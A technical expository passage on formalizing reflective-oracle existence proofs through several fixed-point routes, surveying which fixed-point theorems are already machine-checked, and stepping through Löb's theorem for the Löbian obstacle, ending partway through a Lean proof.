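Fan states his theorem for upper semicontinuous correspondences, meaning that any open set that contains F(x) also contains F(x′) for all x′ close enough to x. Fallenstein's post on multibit oracles instead checks that the graph is closed. Cobzaş proves that a correspondence with closed values in a compact Hausdorff space is upper semicontinuous exactly when its graph is closed, whether or not the space is metrizable. Cole Wyeth, commenting under the post, believed that the substitution requires a metrizable space, which is slightly too strict. Without metrizability,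 though, checking limits of sequences may not be enough to show that a set is closed. In a product of uncountably many copies of [0, 1], the points with only countably many non-zero coordinates form a set that contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it but isn't closed.

The oracle's space avoids this problem because it has only countably many coordinates. If we number them, the distance

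d(x, y) = Σ 2^(−i) |xᵢ − yᵢ|

gives the product topology.

Route A gives the shortest pen-and-paper proof and is a good choice if the library already has the third theorem. Otherwise, the formalizer would have to prove a theorem about all locally convex spaces to use it on one very simple space.

### Route B: Kakutani and compactness

Routes B and C apply standard approximation arguments to the equations for query and eval. The derivations below are new, not taken from the oracle papers, so a formalizer should check them before relying on them.

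A point of A is a fixed point of the correspondence if, for each coordinate, it meets the condition on query′ or eval′ with the prime removed. For each coordinate c, let K_c be the set of points of A that meet the condition for c. We need a point in every K_c.

Each condition mentions at most four coordinates. The longest is for a machine M that calls the oracle, and it mentions eval(M), the eval of each of the two possible next states, and one value of query. Each K_c is closed for the same reason that the graph of the correspondence is closed.

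Any finite collection of the sets K_c has a common point. Let C be a finite set of coordinates, set all coordinates outside C to 0, and apply Kakutani's theorem on the cube [0,1]^C, using only the conditions for coordinates in C. The resulting fixed point, extended by zeros, lies in K_c for every c in C.

By compactness, closed sets in A all share a common point if any finitely many of them do. That point is the fixed point we want. This version of the limit argument uses neither sequences nor countability, so it does not require metrizability. It is essentially Glicksberg's argument, with "ignore all but finitely many coordinates" in place of the neighborhoods V.

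The argument depends on each condition involving only finitely many coordinates. A numerical form of Yablo's paradox shows why. For each i, it has the condition "xᵢ is 1 if all later coordinates are 0, and otherwise xᵢ is 0". The first k conditions have a solution, with x_k = 1 and everything else 0, but no point satisfies all of them. If xᵢ were 1, all later coordinates would be 0, but then the condition on x_{i+1} would require it to be 1. So every xᵢ must be 0, but then the conditions require every xᵢ to be 1. Compactness doesn't rule this out because each condition refers to infinitely many coordinates and the set of points satisfying it isn't closed.

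### Route C: Brouwer alone

Route B needed Kakutani's theorem only because query jumps from 0 to 1 as eval(M) passes p. Route C replaces the jump with a slope that gets steeper as n increases. The function clamp(t) equals 0 for t < 0, t for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, and 1 for t > 1.

Number the coordinates of A, keep the first n of them and read all others as 0. Define a function gₙ from [0,1]ⁿ to itself by these rules:

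- if (M, p) is in R, then query′(M, p) = clamp(1/2 + n(eval(M) − p));
- if (M, p) is outside R, then query′(M, p) is the old oracle's value;
- eval′(M) follows the one-step rules, and is 0 if M halts with an output other than 0 or 1.

All of these are continuous, so gₙ has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Padding it with zeros gives a point (queryₙ, evalₙ) of A. Since A is compact and metrizable, some subsequence of these points converges to (query, eval).

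The limit satisfies the one-step rules for eval. For any machine M, the equation for eval(M) holds exactly at (queryₙ, evalₙ) once eval(M) is among the first n coordinates. Both sides are continuous functions of finitely many coordinates, so the equation also holds in the limit.

The limit satisfies the conditions on query as well. Outside R, queryₙ(M, p) equals the old oracle's value for all large n. For (M, p) in R, suppose that eval(M) > p and let δ = (eval(M) − p)/2. For all large n in the subsequence, evalₙ(M) − p > δ. Once n is also at least 1/(2δ), we get

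1/2 + n(evalₙ(M) − p) > 1/2 + nδ ≥ 1,

so queryₙ(M, p) = 1, and therefore query(M, p) = 1. If eval(M) < p, the same argument gives query(M, p) = 0. If eval(M) = p there is no condition. So (query, eval) is a fixed point of the original correspondence, and the induction on running time from the published proof turns it into a reflective oracle. Since R was arbitrary, this proves both parts of the existence theorem.

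The only fixed-point theorem that Route C needs from a library is a statement of this kind, in Lean:

```lean
theorem brouwer_cube (n : ℕ)
    (g : (Fin n → Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1) → (Fin n → Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1))
    (hg : Continuous g) : ∃ x, g x = x
```

Even an approximate fixed point of each gₙ is enough. If gₙ moves the point by at most 1/n in each coordinate, the equations hold up to an error that vanishes in the limit, so the limit is still reflective. Sperner's lemma, a counting argument about labeled triangulations, gives such approximate fixed points. The usual proof of Brouwer's theorem then takes a limit to make the fixed point exact. A formalizer who has to start from Sperner's lemma can skip that step because the oracle proof takes a limit anyway.

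Leike and colleagues remark that the 2015 proof is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice. The compactness step doesn't need choice for countably many copies of [0, 1]. Repeatedly halving the interval, keeping the left half if it contains infinitely many terms and the right half otherwise, gives a subsequence that converges in the first coordinate. Repeating this within each subsequence for the next coordinate, then taking the diagonal, gives a subsequence that converges in every coordinate. This argument is still not constructive, since no program can decide in general which half contains infinitely many terms. That doesn't matter in Lean or Isabelle, where classical logic is routine, but a formalizer in Agda or Rocq would have to add a classical axiom.

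Route C should also work for the oracles of Wyeth and colleagues, whose machines can have more than two outputs. For these oracles, eval(M) is a probability distribution over the outputs, so missing coordinates and machines that halt without a valid output should default to some fixed distribution instead of 0.

### A worked example for Route C

The liar machine with threshold 1/2 is a poor test of Route C, because its approximate solutions are all exactly 1/2. The same machine with threshold 0.3, M = 1 − O(M, 0.3), shows more. Let q be query(M, 0.3), so that eval(M) = 1 − q, and keep all the coordinates that M uses from the start. The fixed-point equation is

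q = clamp(1/2 + n(1 − q − 0.3)) = 1/2 + n(0.7 − q),

which gives

q = (0.5 + 0.7n)/(1 + n).

This value is always between 0.6 and 0.7, so the clamp has no effect.

| n | query(M, 0.3) | eval(M) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 0.698 | 0.302 |
| limit | 0.7 | 0.3 |

None of the approximations is reflective. With n = 99, M returns 1 with probability 0.302. Since this is above 0.3, a reflective oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, but this one does so with probability 0.698. In the limit, M returns 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so the oracle may answer 1 with probability 0.7. A formalizer therefore has to prove that the oracle is reflective in the limit, because it isn't at any finite n.

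### Route D: a finite game

Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof, their Theorem 5.1, for finite sets R = {(M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ)} that are closed and bounded. R is closed if its machines query the oracle only on pairs in R, and bounded if there is a number B such that no machine in R calls the oracle more than B times, whatever the answers. The proof constructs a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, 0 and 1. Any Nash equilibrium of the game gives an oracle that is reflective on R.

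The first n players represent the oracle's answers. Player i plays 1 with probability xᵢ, which will be the probability that the oracle answers 1 on (Mᵢ, pᵢ). Playing 0 gives a payoff of pᵢ, and playing 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that Mᵢ returns 1. At equilibrium, player i plays 1 for certain if that probability is above pᵢ and 0 for certain if it is below, as reflection requires.

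The other 2nB players are necessary because a machine may make the same oracle query more than once. If Mᵢ queries (M₁, p₁) twice and returns 1 exactly when both answers are 1, it returns 1 with probability x₁². Each player makes only one random choice per game, so payoffs that depend on player 1's action can produce x₁ but not x₁². The game therefore has B copies of each of the first n players, and each copy chooses independently with the same probabilities as the original.

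An auxiliary player keeps each copy honest. The copy gets 1 if it matches the auxiliary player's action and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player gets 1 for playing 0 when the copy plays 1 and the original plays 0, and gets 1 for playing 1 when the copy plays 0 and the original plays 1. Suppose the copy plays 1 with probability r and the original with probability s. The auxiliary player's expected payoff from playing 0, minus that from playing 1, is

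r(1 − s) − s(1 − r) = r − s.

If r > s, the auxiliary player plays 0, so the copy also plays 0 and r = 0, contradicting r > s. If r < s, the auxiliary player plays 1, so the copy also plays 1 and r = 1, contradicting r < s. Hence r = s. The paper's appendix proves this by treating s = 0, s = 1 and 0 < s < 1 separately, but splitting on the sign of r − s is shorter and easier to formalize.

Theorem 5.1 covers only finite sets of questions, so it doesn't give a single oracle for all machines. It also excludes machines with no limit on the number of oracle calls, even those that halt with probability 1, such as a program that repeatedly queries an oracle that returns 1 half the time and halts when it gets a 1. Fallenstein and colleagues say that the proof adapts to oracles with prescribed answers outside R, as in part (ii) of the main theorem, but omit the details. The proof also still depends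 on a fixed-point theorem, since the proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium uses Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem.

We can extend Route D to the full theorem by taking the same kind of limit as in Route C. At stage k, we cut every machine off after k steps, have it return 0 if it hasn't finished, and treat all but the first k questions as having the answer 0. We then let k grow. Stage k takes k(2k + 1) players. This might be worth doing in a library that has Nash's theorem but not Brouwer's. Otherwise, Route C proves the same theorem without the copies.

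| Route | Fixed-point theorem | How it reaches infinitely many questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kakutani-Fan-Glicksberg | Inside the fixed-point theorem | Full theorem |
| B | Kakutani | Closed sets in a compact space | Full theorem |
| C | Brouwer, on cubes | Convergent subsequence | Full theorem |
| D | Nash's theorem for finite games | It doesn't, unless one adds a limit | Finite, closed, bounded R |

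Route C seems the best default. Route B is slightly shorter if the library has Kakutani's theorem.

### Why nothing much weaker can work

Although the oracle's equations are simple, a proof that reflective oracles exist cannot in general avoid Brouwer's theorem, because their existence implies the theorem by fairly elementary steps.

Let x be the probability that a machine M returns 1. A program with a reflective oracle can return a random bit that is 1 with probability x without running M. It starts with the interval [0, 1], asks the oracle whether x is above the midpoint, and tosses a fair coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer. On tails, it repeats the procedure on the half of the interval indicated by the answer. If x is below 1/2, for example, the program can return 1 only after tails on the first toss. It then returns 1 with probability 2x, because x is a fraction 2x of the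 way along [0, 1/2], so the overall probability is 1/2 · 2x = x. The program halts with probability 1, after two rounds on average.

M can use this procedure to produce two bits about its own output, then return 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The probability x that M returns 1 then satisfies x = 1 − x², so x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The oracle must answer correctly whether each rational threshold lies above or below this number. Any oracle that is reflective about M therefore encodes a solution of x = h(x) for h(x) = 1 − x².

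The same argument works for any continuous function h from [0,1]^m to itself. Take m machines, and write xⱼ for the probability that machine j returns 1. Machine j asks threshold questions about x₁, …, x_m and uses a table to look up which values h takes near the point x = (x₁, …, x_m). It does this until it can place the j-th coordinate of h(x) in the lower or upper two-thirds of [0,1]. With probability 1/3, it then returns 0 if it found the lower two-thirds and 1 if it found the upper. With the remaining probability 2/3, it repeats the procedure with those two-thirds as the new interval. The probability that it returns 1 is therefore exactly the j-th coordinate of h(x). Hence x = h(x), which proves Brouwer's theorem for the cube. If h isn't computable, the table has to be part of the machine model. The version of the existence theorem with states and an arbitrary step function allows this.

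A more abstract form of this argument goes back to William Lawvere's fixed-point theorem. Suppose f(0), f(1), f(2), … is a list of functions from ℕ to [0, 1]. Given h from [0, 1] to itself, define g(n) = h(f(n)(n)). If g is on the list, say g = f(i), then g(i) = h(f(i)(i)) = h(g(i)), so g(i) is a fixed point of h. Ordinary programs can't list all computable functions from ℕ to ℕ, because adding 1 along the diagonal would give a computable function that isn't on the list. Programs with a reflective oracle can list all functions from ℕ to [0, 1] that such programs realize as output probabilities, which is called the converse Lawvere property. The coin-tossing procedure makes this possible because it halts even when it queries the oracle about a machine that doesn't halt, so every program gives a function on the list.

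This argument shows that any proof of the oracle's existence contains most of a proof of Brouwer's theorem. It is not a new proof of Brouwer's theorem, because the oracle's existence itself depends on a fixed-point theorem. A formalizer can hope for an easier proof only by giving up generality. If the machines of interest never query the oracle about one another in a circle, one can compute the oracle's answers one after another.

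## Which fixed-point theorems are already machine-checked

Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light all have machine-checked proofs of Brouwer's theorem, so a formalizer who follows Route C doesn't have to prove it from scratch. How much work is left depends on whether the proof is in a maintained library, a separate repository or a benchmark solution. Maintainers keep a library's theorems working across releases, but a theorem in a separate repository can stop compiling when the library it depends on changes. A benchmark is a list of statements for people and AI systems to prove, and a solution shows only that a checker accepted a proof of one exact statement.

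### Lean 3: Brouwer by homology

Brendan Murphy wrote the first of the Lean proofs discussed here, a proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in Lean 3, the version before the current one. When Tan (2023) asked in April whether Mathlib had the theorem, Joël Riou replied that it didn't and pointed to Murphy's separate project. Vierkantor added the proof to Lean's list of 100 well-known theorems a few months after Murphy finished it (*chore(100.yaml): Brouwer fix point*).

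The homology proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is by contradiction. Suppose a continuous function f from a closed ball to itself has no fixed point. For each x, the ray from f(x) through x leaves the ball at some point r(x). The function r is continuous, maps the ball onto its boundary sphere, and fixes every point of the sphere. Homology, which assigns to each space groups that roughly count its holes, rules out such a function, because the sphere has a hole and the ball doesn't. The proof is short on paper, but formalizing it requires the homology groups of spheres.

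*Brouwer's theorem* (metakuntyyy, 2024), a discussion thread, explains why nobody had moved Murphy's proof to Lean 4. Murphy said the project was already out of date with Mathlib when he completed it, and broke when he updated it. Michael Rothgang, who described himself as a bystander, thought it contained about ten thousand lines, because Murphy had copied in parts of another large Lean project. Mathlib had also since reorganized its homological algebra. Johan Commelin therefore recommended rewriting the proof, using the old code as a detailed blueprint. The reflective-oracle proof doesn't need this rewrite, because Lean 4 now has a more elementary proof of Brouwer's theorem.

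### Lean 4: from Scarf's theorem to Brouwer and Nash

Lyu (2025), in *Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem*, announced that proof in September 2025. Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, describe the full development, which also proves Nash's theorem and takes 4,768 lines in five files. It begins with a combinatorial theorem by Herbert Scarf about a finite set T of points. There is a finite set of indices, each index i comes with its own ordering of T, and a coloring assigns one index to each point. The theorem uses three definitions:

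- A set σ of points is dominant for a set C of indices if, for every point y of T, there is an index i in C such that no point of σ comes before y in ordering i.
- A room is a pair (σ, C) in which σ is dominant for C and has as many points as C has indices.
- A room is colorful if the colors of its points are exactly the indices in C.

Scarf's theorem is that the number of colorful rooms is odd, so there is at least one.

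To derive Brouwer's theorem from this, Lyu and Li take T to be a grid on the simplex, the set of points with n non-negative coordinates that add up to 1. The grid consists of the points whose coordinates are all multiples of 1/l. There is one index for each coordinate, and ordering i compares the i-th coordinates, with a rule for breaking ties. Since the coordinates of x and of f(x) both add up to 1, f can't lower all of them, so f(x)ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for at least one i. The color of x is one such i.

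In one dimension this amounts to looking for a change of sign. A number t between 0 and 1 corresponds to the point (t, 1 − t). The earlier example, f(t) = 1 − t², has its fixed point at about 0.618. With l = 10, f raises t at 0, 0.1, …, 0.6, so these points get color 1, and it lowers t at 0.7, …, 1, so these get color 2. Each pair of neighboring grid points is a room with C = {1, 2}, and each endpoint by itself is a room with a single index in C. The only colorful room is {0.6, 0.7}. With l = 100 it is {0.61, 0.62}.

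The proof that the number of colorful rooms is odd counts the boundaries between rooms, which Lyu and Li call doors. A door is a dominant pair with one more index than it has points. For a fixed color i, the proof counts only the doors that lack exactly the color i, once for each room they belong to. One of these doors has no points and belongs to one room, while each of the others belongs to two, so the total is odd. Each colorful room has one such door, and every other room has none or two, so the number of colorful rooms is also odd.

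Lyu and Li prove that any two points of a colorful room differ by less than 2(n + 1)/l in each coordinate, and that coordinates outside C are below (n + 1)/l, so the rooms shrink as the grid gets finer. They pass to a subsequence of grids on which C stays the same and the rooms converge to a point z. Then zᵢ = 0 for i outside C, and f(z)ᵢ ≥ zᵢ for i in C by continuity. The coordinates of z in C add up to 1, and those of f(z) can't add up to more, so f(z) = z.

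Nash's theorem needs Brouwer's theorem on a product of simplices, one for each player's mixed strategies. Lyu and Li embed the product in one larger simplex with a map e that scales each player's coordinates and lists them together. They also define a continuous projection p back to the product, with p(e(x)) = x. It rescales each player's block of coordinates to sum to 1. A block of zeros can't be rescaled, so p first moves the point toward the center if necessary. If g is a continuous function from the product to itself, then e ∘ g ∘ p is a continuous function from the larger simplex to itself, so it has a fixed point z. Applying p to both sides of z = e(g(p(z))) gives p(z) = g(p(z)), so p(z) is a fixed point of g.

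This product theorem is almost exactly what Route C needs. The map t ↦ (t, 1 − t) identifies the interval [0, 1] with the two-coordinate simplex, so the cube [0, 1]ⁿ is a product of n such simplices. A short lemma should convert the product theorem into `brouwer_cube`, with the trivial case n = 0 handled separately.

The theorem is named `Brouwer_Product` on the repository's page in Reservoir, Lean's package index (*Game Theory Formalization in Lean*). Another project can import it, but the repository is tied to version 4.35.0 of both Lean and Mathlib, so the oracle project would have to use those versions or update Lyu and Li's code. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second proof checker, Nanoda, automatically rechecks the theorems.

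### Mathlib and the lean-eval benchmark

Mathlib has Banach's fixed-point theorem, which applies to functions that shrink all distances by at least a fixed factor. The functions in Route C get steeper as n grows, so Banach's theorem doesn't help. lean-eval's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* notes that searching Mathlib for "brouwer" finds only Brouwerian lattices and logics. lean-eval's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem* notes that searching for "kakutani" finds only the Riesz-Markov-Kakutani representation theorem, which is a different result.

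These entries belong to lean-eval, a public benchmark of hard Lean formalization problems. It launched in June 2026, according to *About*, a page by Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. According to lean-eval's entry *Schauder fixed-point theorem*, around May 2026 Mathlib had accepted part of the work on Sperner's lemma, and Brouwer's theorem was in an open pull request, number 36770. A formalizer should check that pull request before writing any code, because a version merged into Mathlib would be better than a separate repository.

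Schauder's theorem is the version of Brouwer's for compact convex sets in a Banach space, a complete normed vector space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Four submissions have solved this entry:

| AI system | Schauder | Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Seed Prover (ByteDance) | May 26, 2026 | May 25, 2026 |
| "Stealth Model" | May 26, 2026 | June 2, 2026 |
| Aleph Prover (Logical Intelligence) | May 28, 2026 | May 28, 2026 |
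| Aristotle (Harmonic) | June 1, 2026 | May 29, 2026 |

The dates for Nash's theorem come from lean-eval's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*. Its submitter, Kim Morrison, had found no earlier formalization in any major proof assistant.

Applying the Schauder solutions to ℝᵈ also proves lean-eval's version of Brouwer's theorem in about one line, because ℝᵈ is a Banach space and the two Lean statements have the same hypotheses on K and f. Route C could use Schauder's theorem instead of Brouwer's and apply it to all the oracle's coordinates at once. The formalizer would then have to place the oracle's space inside a Banach space and show that the topologies agree, which is probably more work than setting all but n coordinates to 0.

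The Kakutani entry has a full Lean statement that Route B could use. The statement assumes that F is upper hemicontinuous (called upper semicontinuous in Fan's theorem), so the formalizer has to derive this property from the closed graph. It also takes F to be a correspondence on all of ℝᵈ. If F is defined only on K, the formalizer can set F(x) = ∅ everywhere else. F is then still upper hemicontinuous under the usual definition, because K is closed, and the theorem requires non-empty values only on K.

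Anyone who wants Kakutani's theorem should first look for a solution on the leaderboard. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* links to accepted proofs when they are public. The top system there, Axiom Prover, has solved 264 problems, including some far harder than deriving Kakutani's theorem from Brouwer's. Three other Lean projects from the summer of 2026 are also worth searching:

- EconLib, a library of economic theory.
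- Tau Ceti, a collection of AI-written mathematics built on Mathlib.
- Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified results.

A public benchmark solution is a proof that a formalizer can copy into another project and recheck with Lean's kernel, but the formalizer then has to maintain it. Perhaps nobody has reviewed the code for readability or split it into reusable lemmas, and a later version of Mathlib may break it. That may be acceptable for a single theorem with a clear statement, like Brouwer's. Lyu and Li's repository is still safer, because it has documentation and its statement already applies to the cube.

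### Isabelle and HOL Light

Brouwer's theorem is in HOL-Analysis, a library that comes with Isabelle. (lean-eval's entry wrongly suggests the Archive of Formal Proofs.) John Harrison wrote the proof for HOL Light (copyright 1998 to 2008), and Robert Himmelmann translated it for Isabelle. The Isabelle file, by Harrison, Himmelmann and LCP, in *Results connected with topological dimension*, follows a combinatorial proof that Harold Kuhn published in 1960. According to a comment in the file, the script is "quite messy" but needs no topological machinery and no barycentric subdivision, the usual way of cutting simplices into smaller ones.

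Kuhn's proof works on a grid in the n-dimensional unit cube. We start at a grid point and increase each coordinate by one step, one at a time, in some order. The n + 1 points along the way are the corners of a small simplex. In two dimensions, the two orders give the triangles with corners (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), which together make up a grid square. Simplices built this way are easy to describe with functions on natural numbers.

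Each point x gets a label 0 or 1 for each coordinate. Label 0 implies f(x)ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and label 1 implies f(x)ᵢ ≤ xᵢ. A counting argument much like the one for Scarf's rooms shows that both labels occur for every coordinate in some small simplex. By continuity, f moves the points of this simplex very little when the grid is fine. If f had no fixed point, the distance from x to f(x) would have a positive minimum on the compact cube, but a fine enough grid gives points where the distance is smaller than that minimum.

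However, the library theorem is harder to use for Route C in Isabelle than in Lean. Route C needs the cube [0, 1]ⁿ for every n within one proof. In Lean, n is an argument of `brouwer_cube`. Isabelle's types can't depend on a number, so its library represents ℝⁿ by a type whose dimension is fixed. HOL Light and HOL4 have the same restriction.

The library's own lemmas can be used to get around this. The combinatorial part of the Isabelle file treats n as an ordinary natural number and grid points as functions from ℕ to ℕ, so it already covers every dimension. A formalizer could apply it to the functions in Route C and redo only the labeling and the continuity estimate. This would give an approximate fixed point for each n, which is enough for the oracle proof. It is more work than importing the finished theorem, but it avoids reproving the hard combinatorial part.

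It is unclear whether the Archive of Formal Proofs, the HOL Light library or the Mizar library contains Kakutani's or Schauder's theorem. The answer matters only for Routes A and B.

### Rocq, Agda and constructive proofs

lean-eval also lists a proof of Brouwer's theorem in Rocq, but doesn't give its author or method. It lists none in Agda. Both systems use constructive logic by default, in which a proof that something exists has to provide a way to construct it. Brouwer's theorem in its exact form isn't provable in such a logic, even in one dimension.

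To see why, let c(x) be the number in [1/3, 2/3] closest to x, and define f(x) = c(x) + a on [0, 1], where a is a real number between −1/3 and 1/3. The fixed points of f are:

- only 2/3 + a, if a > 0;
- only 1/3 + a, if a < 0;
- every point of [1/3, 2/3], if a = 0.

Suppose we could always construct an exact fixed point x. By computing x accurately enough, we could establish either x > 1/3 or x < 2/3. If x > 1/3, then a can't be negative, because a negative a would make x equal to 1/3 + a, which is below 1/3. If x < 2/3, then a can't be positive. So for every such a we could decide between a ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0.

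No general method can decide whether a real number a satisfies a ≥ 0 or a ≤ 0. Suppose a program can check each case of an open conjecture about natural numbers, and let k ≥ 2 be the first counterexample, if there is one. Let a be 2^−k if k is even, −2^−k if k is odd, and 0 if there is no counterexample. We can compute a to any accuracy by checking enough cases. But deciding that a ≥ 0 would prove that the first counterexample, if there is one, is even, and deciding that a ≤ 0 would prove that it is odd. Constructive logic can't derive either answer from approximations alone.

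A finite search can find an approximate fixed point even when it cannot find an exact one. In the example, f moves the point 1/2 by only |a|, whatever the sign of a. In general, if we know how fine a grid f requires for a given tolerance, searching that grid finds a point that f moves by less than the tolerance. This seems to be why Schoen (2021), in *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, presents a proof through Sperner's lemma as "almost constructive". The non-constructive step is going from approximate to exact fixed points.

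At most the combinatorial part of the Lean proof is constructive, although Lyu's announcement describes the proof as a whole that way. The proof chooses a convergent subsequence. The repository's audit also lists Lean's axiom of choice, but that alone is weak evidence, because ordinary analysis in Mathlib uses the axiom throughout.

In Rocq or Agda, the exact theorem therefore needs a classical axiom, such as the law of excluded middle, just as the limit in Route C does. Another proof of the oracle's existence shouldn't avoid this. As the coin-tossing procedure showed, a reflective oracle gives exact fixed points of continuous functions, including the f above, so a constructive proof that the oracle exists would decide the sign question too. The axiom stops the proof from running as a program, but that matters little here because the oracle proof isn't meant to compute anything.

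### Status as of October 2026

| Theorem | System | Method | Where it is | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | HOL Light | Kuhn's lemmas | Harrison's HOL Light development | 1998–2008 |
| Brouwer | Isabelle | Kuhn's lemmas, from HOL Light | HOL-Analysis library | After the HOL Light version |
| Brouwer | Lean 3 | Homology | Separate repository, out of date | By April 2023 |
| Brouwer, simplices and products | Lean 4 | Scarf's theorem | Separate repository, importable | Announced September 2025, paper July 2026 |
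| Brouwer | Lean 4 | Sperner's lemma, apparently | Mathlib pull request 36770 | Open around May 2026 |
| Brouwer | Rocq | Not given | Listed by lean-eval without details | Not given |
| Schauder | Lean 4 | Not given | lean-eval solutions | From May 26, 2026 |
| Nash | Lean 4 | Not given | lean-eval solutions | From May 25, 2026 |
| Nash | Lean 4 | Brouwer on products | Lyu and Li's repository | Paper July 2026 |
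| Kakutani | Lean 4 | Statement and proof sketch | lean-eval problem, not in Mathlib | 2026 |

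## The Löbian obstacle and what its proof uses

The proof of the Löbian obstacle has a short propositional core and needs none of the topology behind reflective oracles. It is harder to decide how much of the agent to model, and whether to construct a provability predicate for PA or assume the few properties of □ that the proof uses.

### From the agent's criterion to □φ → φ

The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper have a goal G, which is a sentence in the language of T. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, they don't maximize utility. They act only when they can prove that the action implies the goal. If Do(b) is the sentence "the agent performs action b", the criterion is:

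perform b only if T proves Do(b) → G.

The paper weakens the goal to "either nothing changes or G holds", so that an agent may always do nothing. The simpler version is enough to show the problem.

Suppose a parent can perform an action a that builds a child with the same criterion. To approve a, the parent needs a proof of Do(a) → G. By reading the child's source code, it can prove in T that the child, once built, will perform some action b, and that the child performs b only if T proves the sentence φ_b, defined as Do(b) → G. The parent can therefore prove Do(b) → □φ_b. To conclude G, it needs φ_b itself, so the missing step is □φ_b → φ_b.

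The parent needs this step for every b that the child might choose, because it can't predict the choice. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this restriction the Vingean principle and enforce it by letting the parent mention the child's actions only under a quantifier, as in "for every action b".

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ_b → φ_b, it already proves φ_b. Suppose a child's goal is that some plants are alive on Friday, and one of its possible actions is to throw them off the balcony. If the parent trusts the child in the required way, the parent's theory proves "if the child throws the plants off the balcony, they are alive on Friday". The child's criterion then permits this and every other action, so the parent gains nothing by delegating to a child that checks proofs.

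A proof assistant would expose a gap here. The parent needs □φ_b → φ_b only under the assumption Do(a), that it builds the child, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to Do(a) → (□φ_b → φ_b). We can close the gap by assuming that T proves Do(b) → Do(a), meaning that the child acts only if the parent builds it. Then Do(a) → φ_b is equivalent to φ_b, so the assumption Do(a) is no longer needed. A formal statement of the obstacle should include the hypothesis that T proves Do(b) → Do(a).

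### The three conditions and the diagonal lemma

Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ". This is a claim about T in the metatheory, while □φ is a sentence in T's own language. The proof of Löb's theorem uses three derivability conditions:

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds for PA because a proof is a finite object, and PA can prove that the computation checking it succeeds. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding one more step gives a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 proved inside T, which makes it the hardest of the three to formalize.

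The proof also needs the diagonal lemma. For every formula F(x) with one free variable, the lemma supplies a sentence ψ such that T proves that ψ is equivalent to F applied to the code of ψ. Löb's theorem needs only one case, a sentence ψ with

T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

Informally, ψ means "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

D1 applies only to theorems of T. It doesn't imply that T proves φ → □φ, and it doesn't extend to sentences proved from extra assumptions. For example, PA with the added axiom ¬□(0 = 1) proves that axiom but, if consistent, doesn't prove □¬□(0 = 1), because □ still refers to proofs in PA alone. Many formalizations define ⊢ with a list of assumptions on its left. In those, D1 must require the list to be empty.

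### Löb's theorem, line by line

Assume that T proves □φ → φ, and let ψ be the sentence from the diagonal lemma.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 3 | (□ψ → φ) → ψ | Diagonal lemma |
| 4 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | D1, line 2 |
| 5 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | D2, line 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | D2, line 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 8 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
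| 9 | □ψ → φ | Lines 8 and 1 |
| 10 | ψ | Lines 9 and 3 |
| 11 | □ψ | D1, line 10 |
| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

The assumption enters only at line 9. Lines 2 to 8 prove □ψ → □φ for any φ, so a formalizer can make them a separate lemma. Line 3 also implies φ → ψ, from which D1 and D2 give the converse, □φ → □ψ.

Taking φ to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. ψ is then equivalent to ¬□ψ, so ψ is Gödel's sentence "T does not prove this sentence".

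Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proves □φ → φ, then T + ¬φ, the theory T with the added axiom ¬φ, proves ¬□φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, since T proves φ exactly when T + ¬φ is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem T + ¬φ is inconsistent, so T proves φ. This is a shortcut if a library already has the second incompleteness theorem for all theories of the form T + ¬φ; a version for PA alone isn't enough.

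### The conditional theorem

The easier formal target is a theorem about any predicate that satisfies the conditions. It treats sentences as elements of an arbitrary type and takes everything else as a hypothesis. In Lean, the statement and its whole proof might look like this:

```lean
theorem loeb {S : Type} (Prov : S → Prop) (imp : S → S → S) (box : S → S)
    (mp  : ∀ {a b}, Prov (imp a b) → Prov a → Prov b)
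    (ax1 : ∀ a b, Prov (imp a (imp b a)))
    (ax2 : ∀ a b c, Prov (imp (imp a (imp b c)) (imp (imp a b) (imp a c))))
    (D1  : ∀ {a}, Prov a → Prov (box a))
    (D2  : ∀ a b, Prov (imp (box (imp a b)) (imp (box a) (box b))))
    (D3  : ∀ a, Prov (imp (box a) (box (box a))))
    (diag : ∀ p, ∃ s, Prov (imp s (imp (box s) p)) ∧
                      Prov (imp (imp (box s) p) s))
    {p : S} (h : Prov (imp (box p) p)) : Prov p := by
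  obtain ⟨s, l2, l3⟩ := diag p
  have trans : ∀ {a b c}, Prov (imp a b) → Prov (imp b c) → Prov (imp a c) :=
    fun hab hbc => mp (mp (ax2 _ _ _) (mp (ax1 _ _) hbc)) hab
  have l5 : Prov (imp (box s) (box (imp (box s) p))) := mp (D2 _ _) (D1 l2)
  have l6 : Prov (imp (box s) (imp (box (box s)) (box p))) := trans l5 (D2 _ _)
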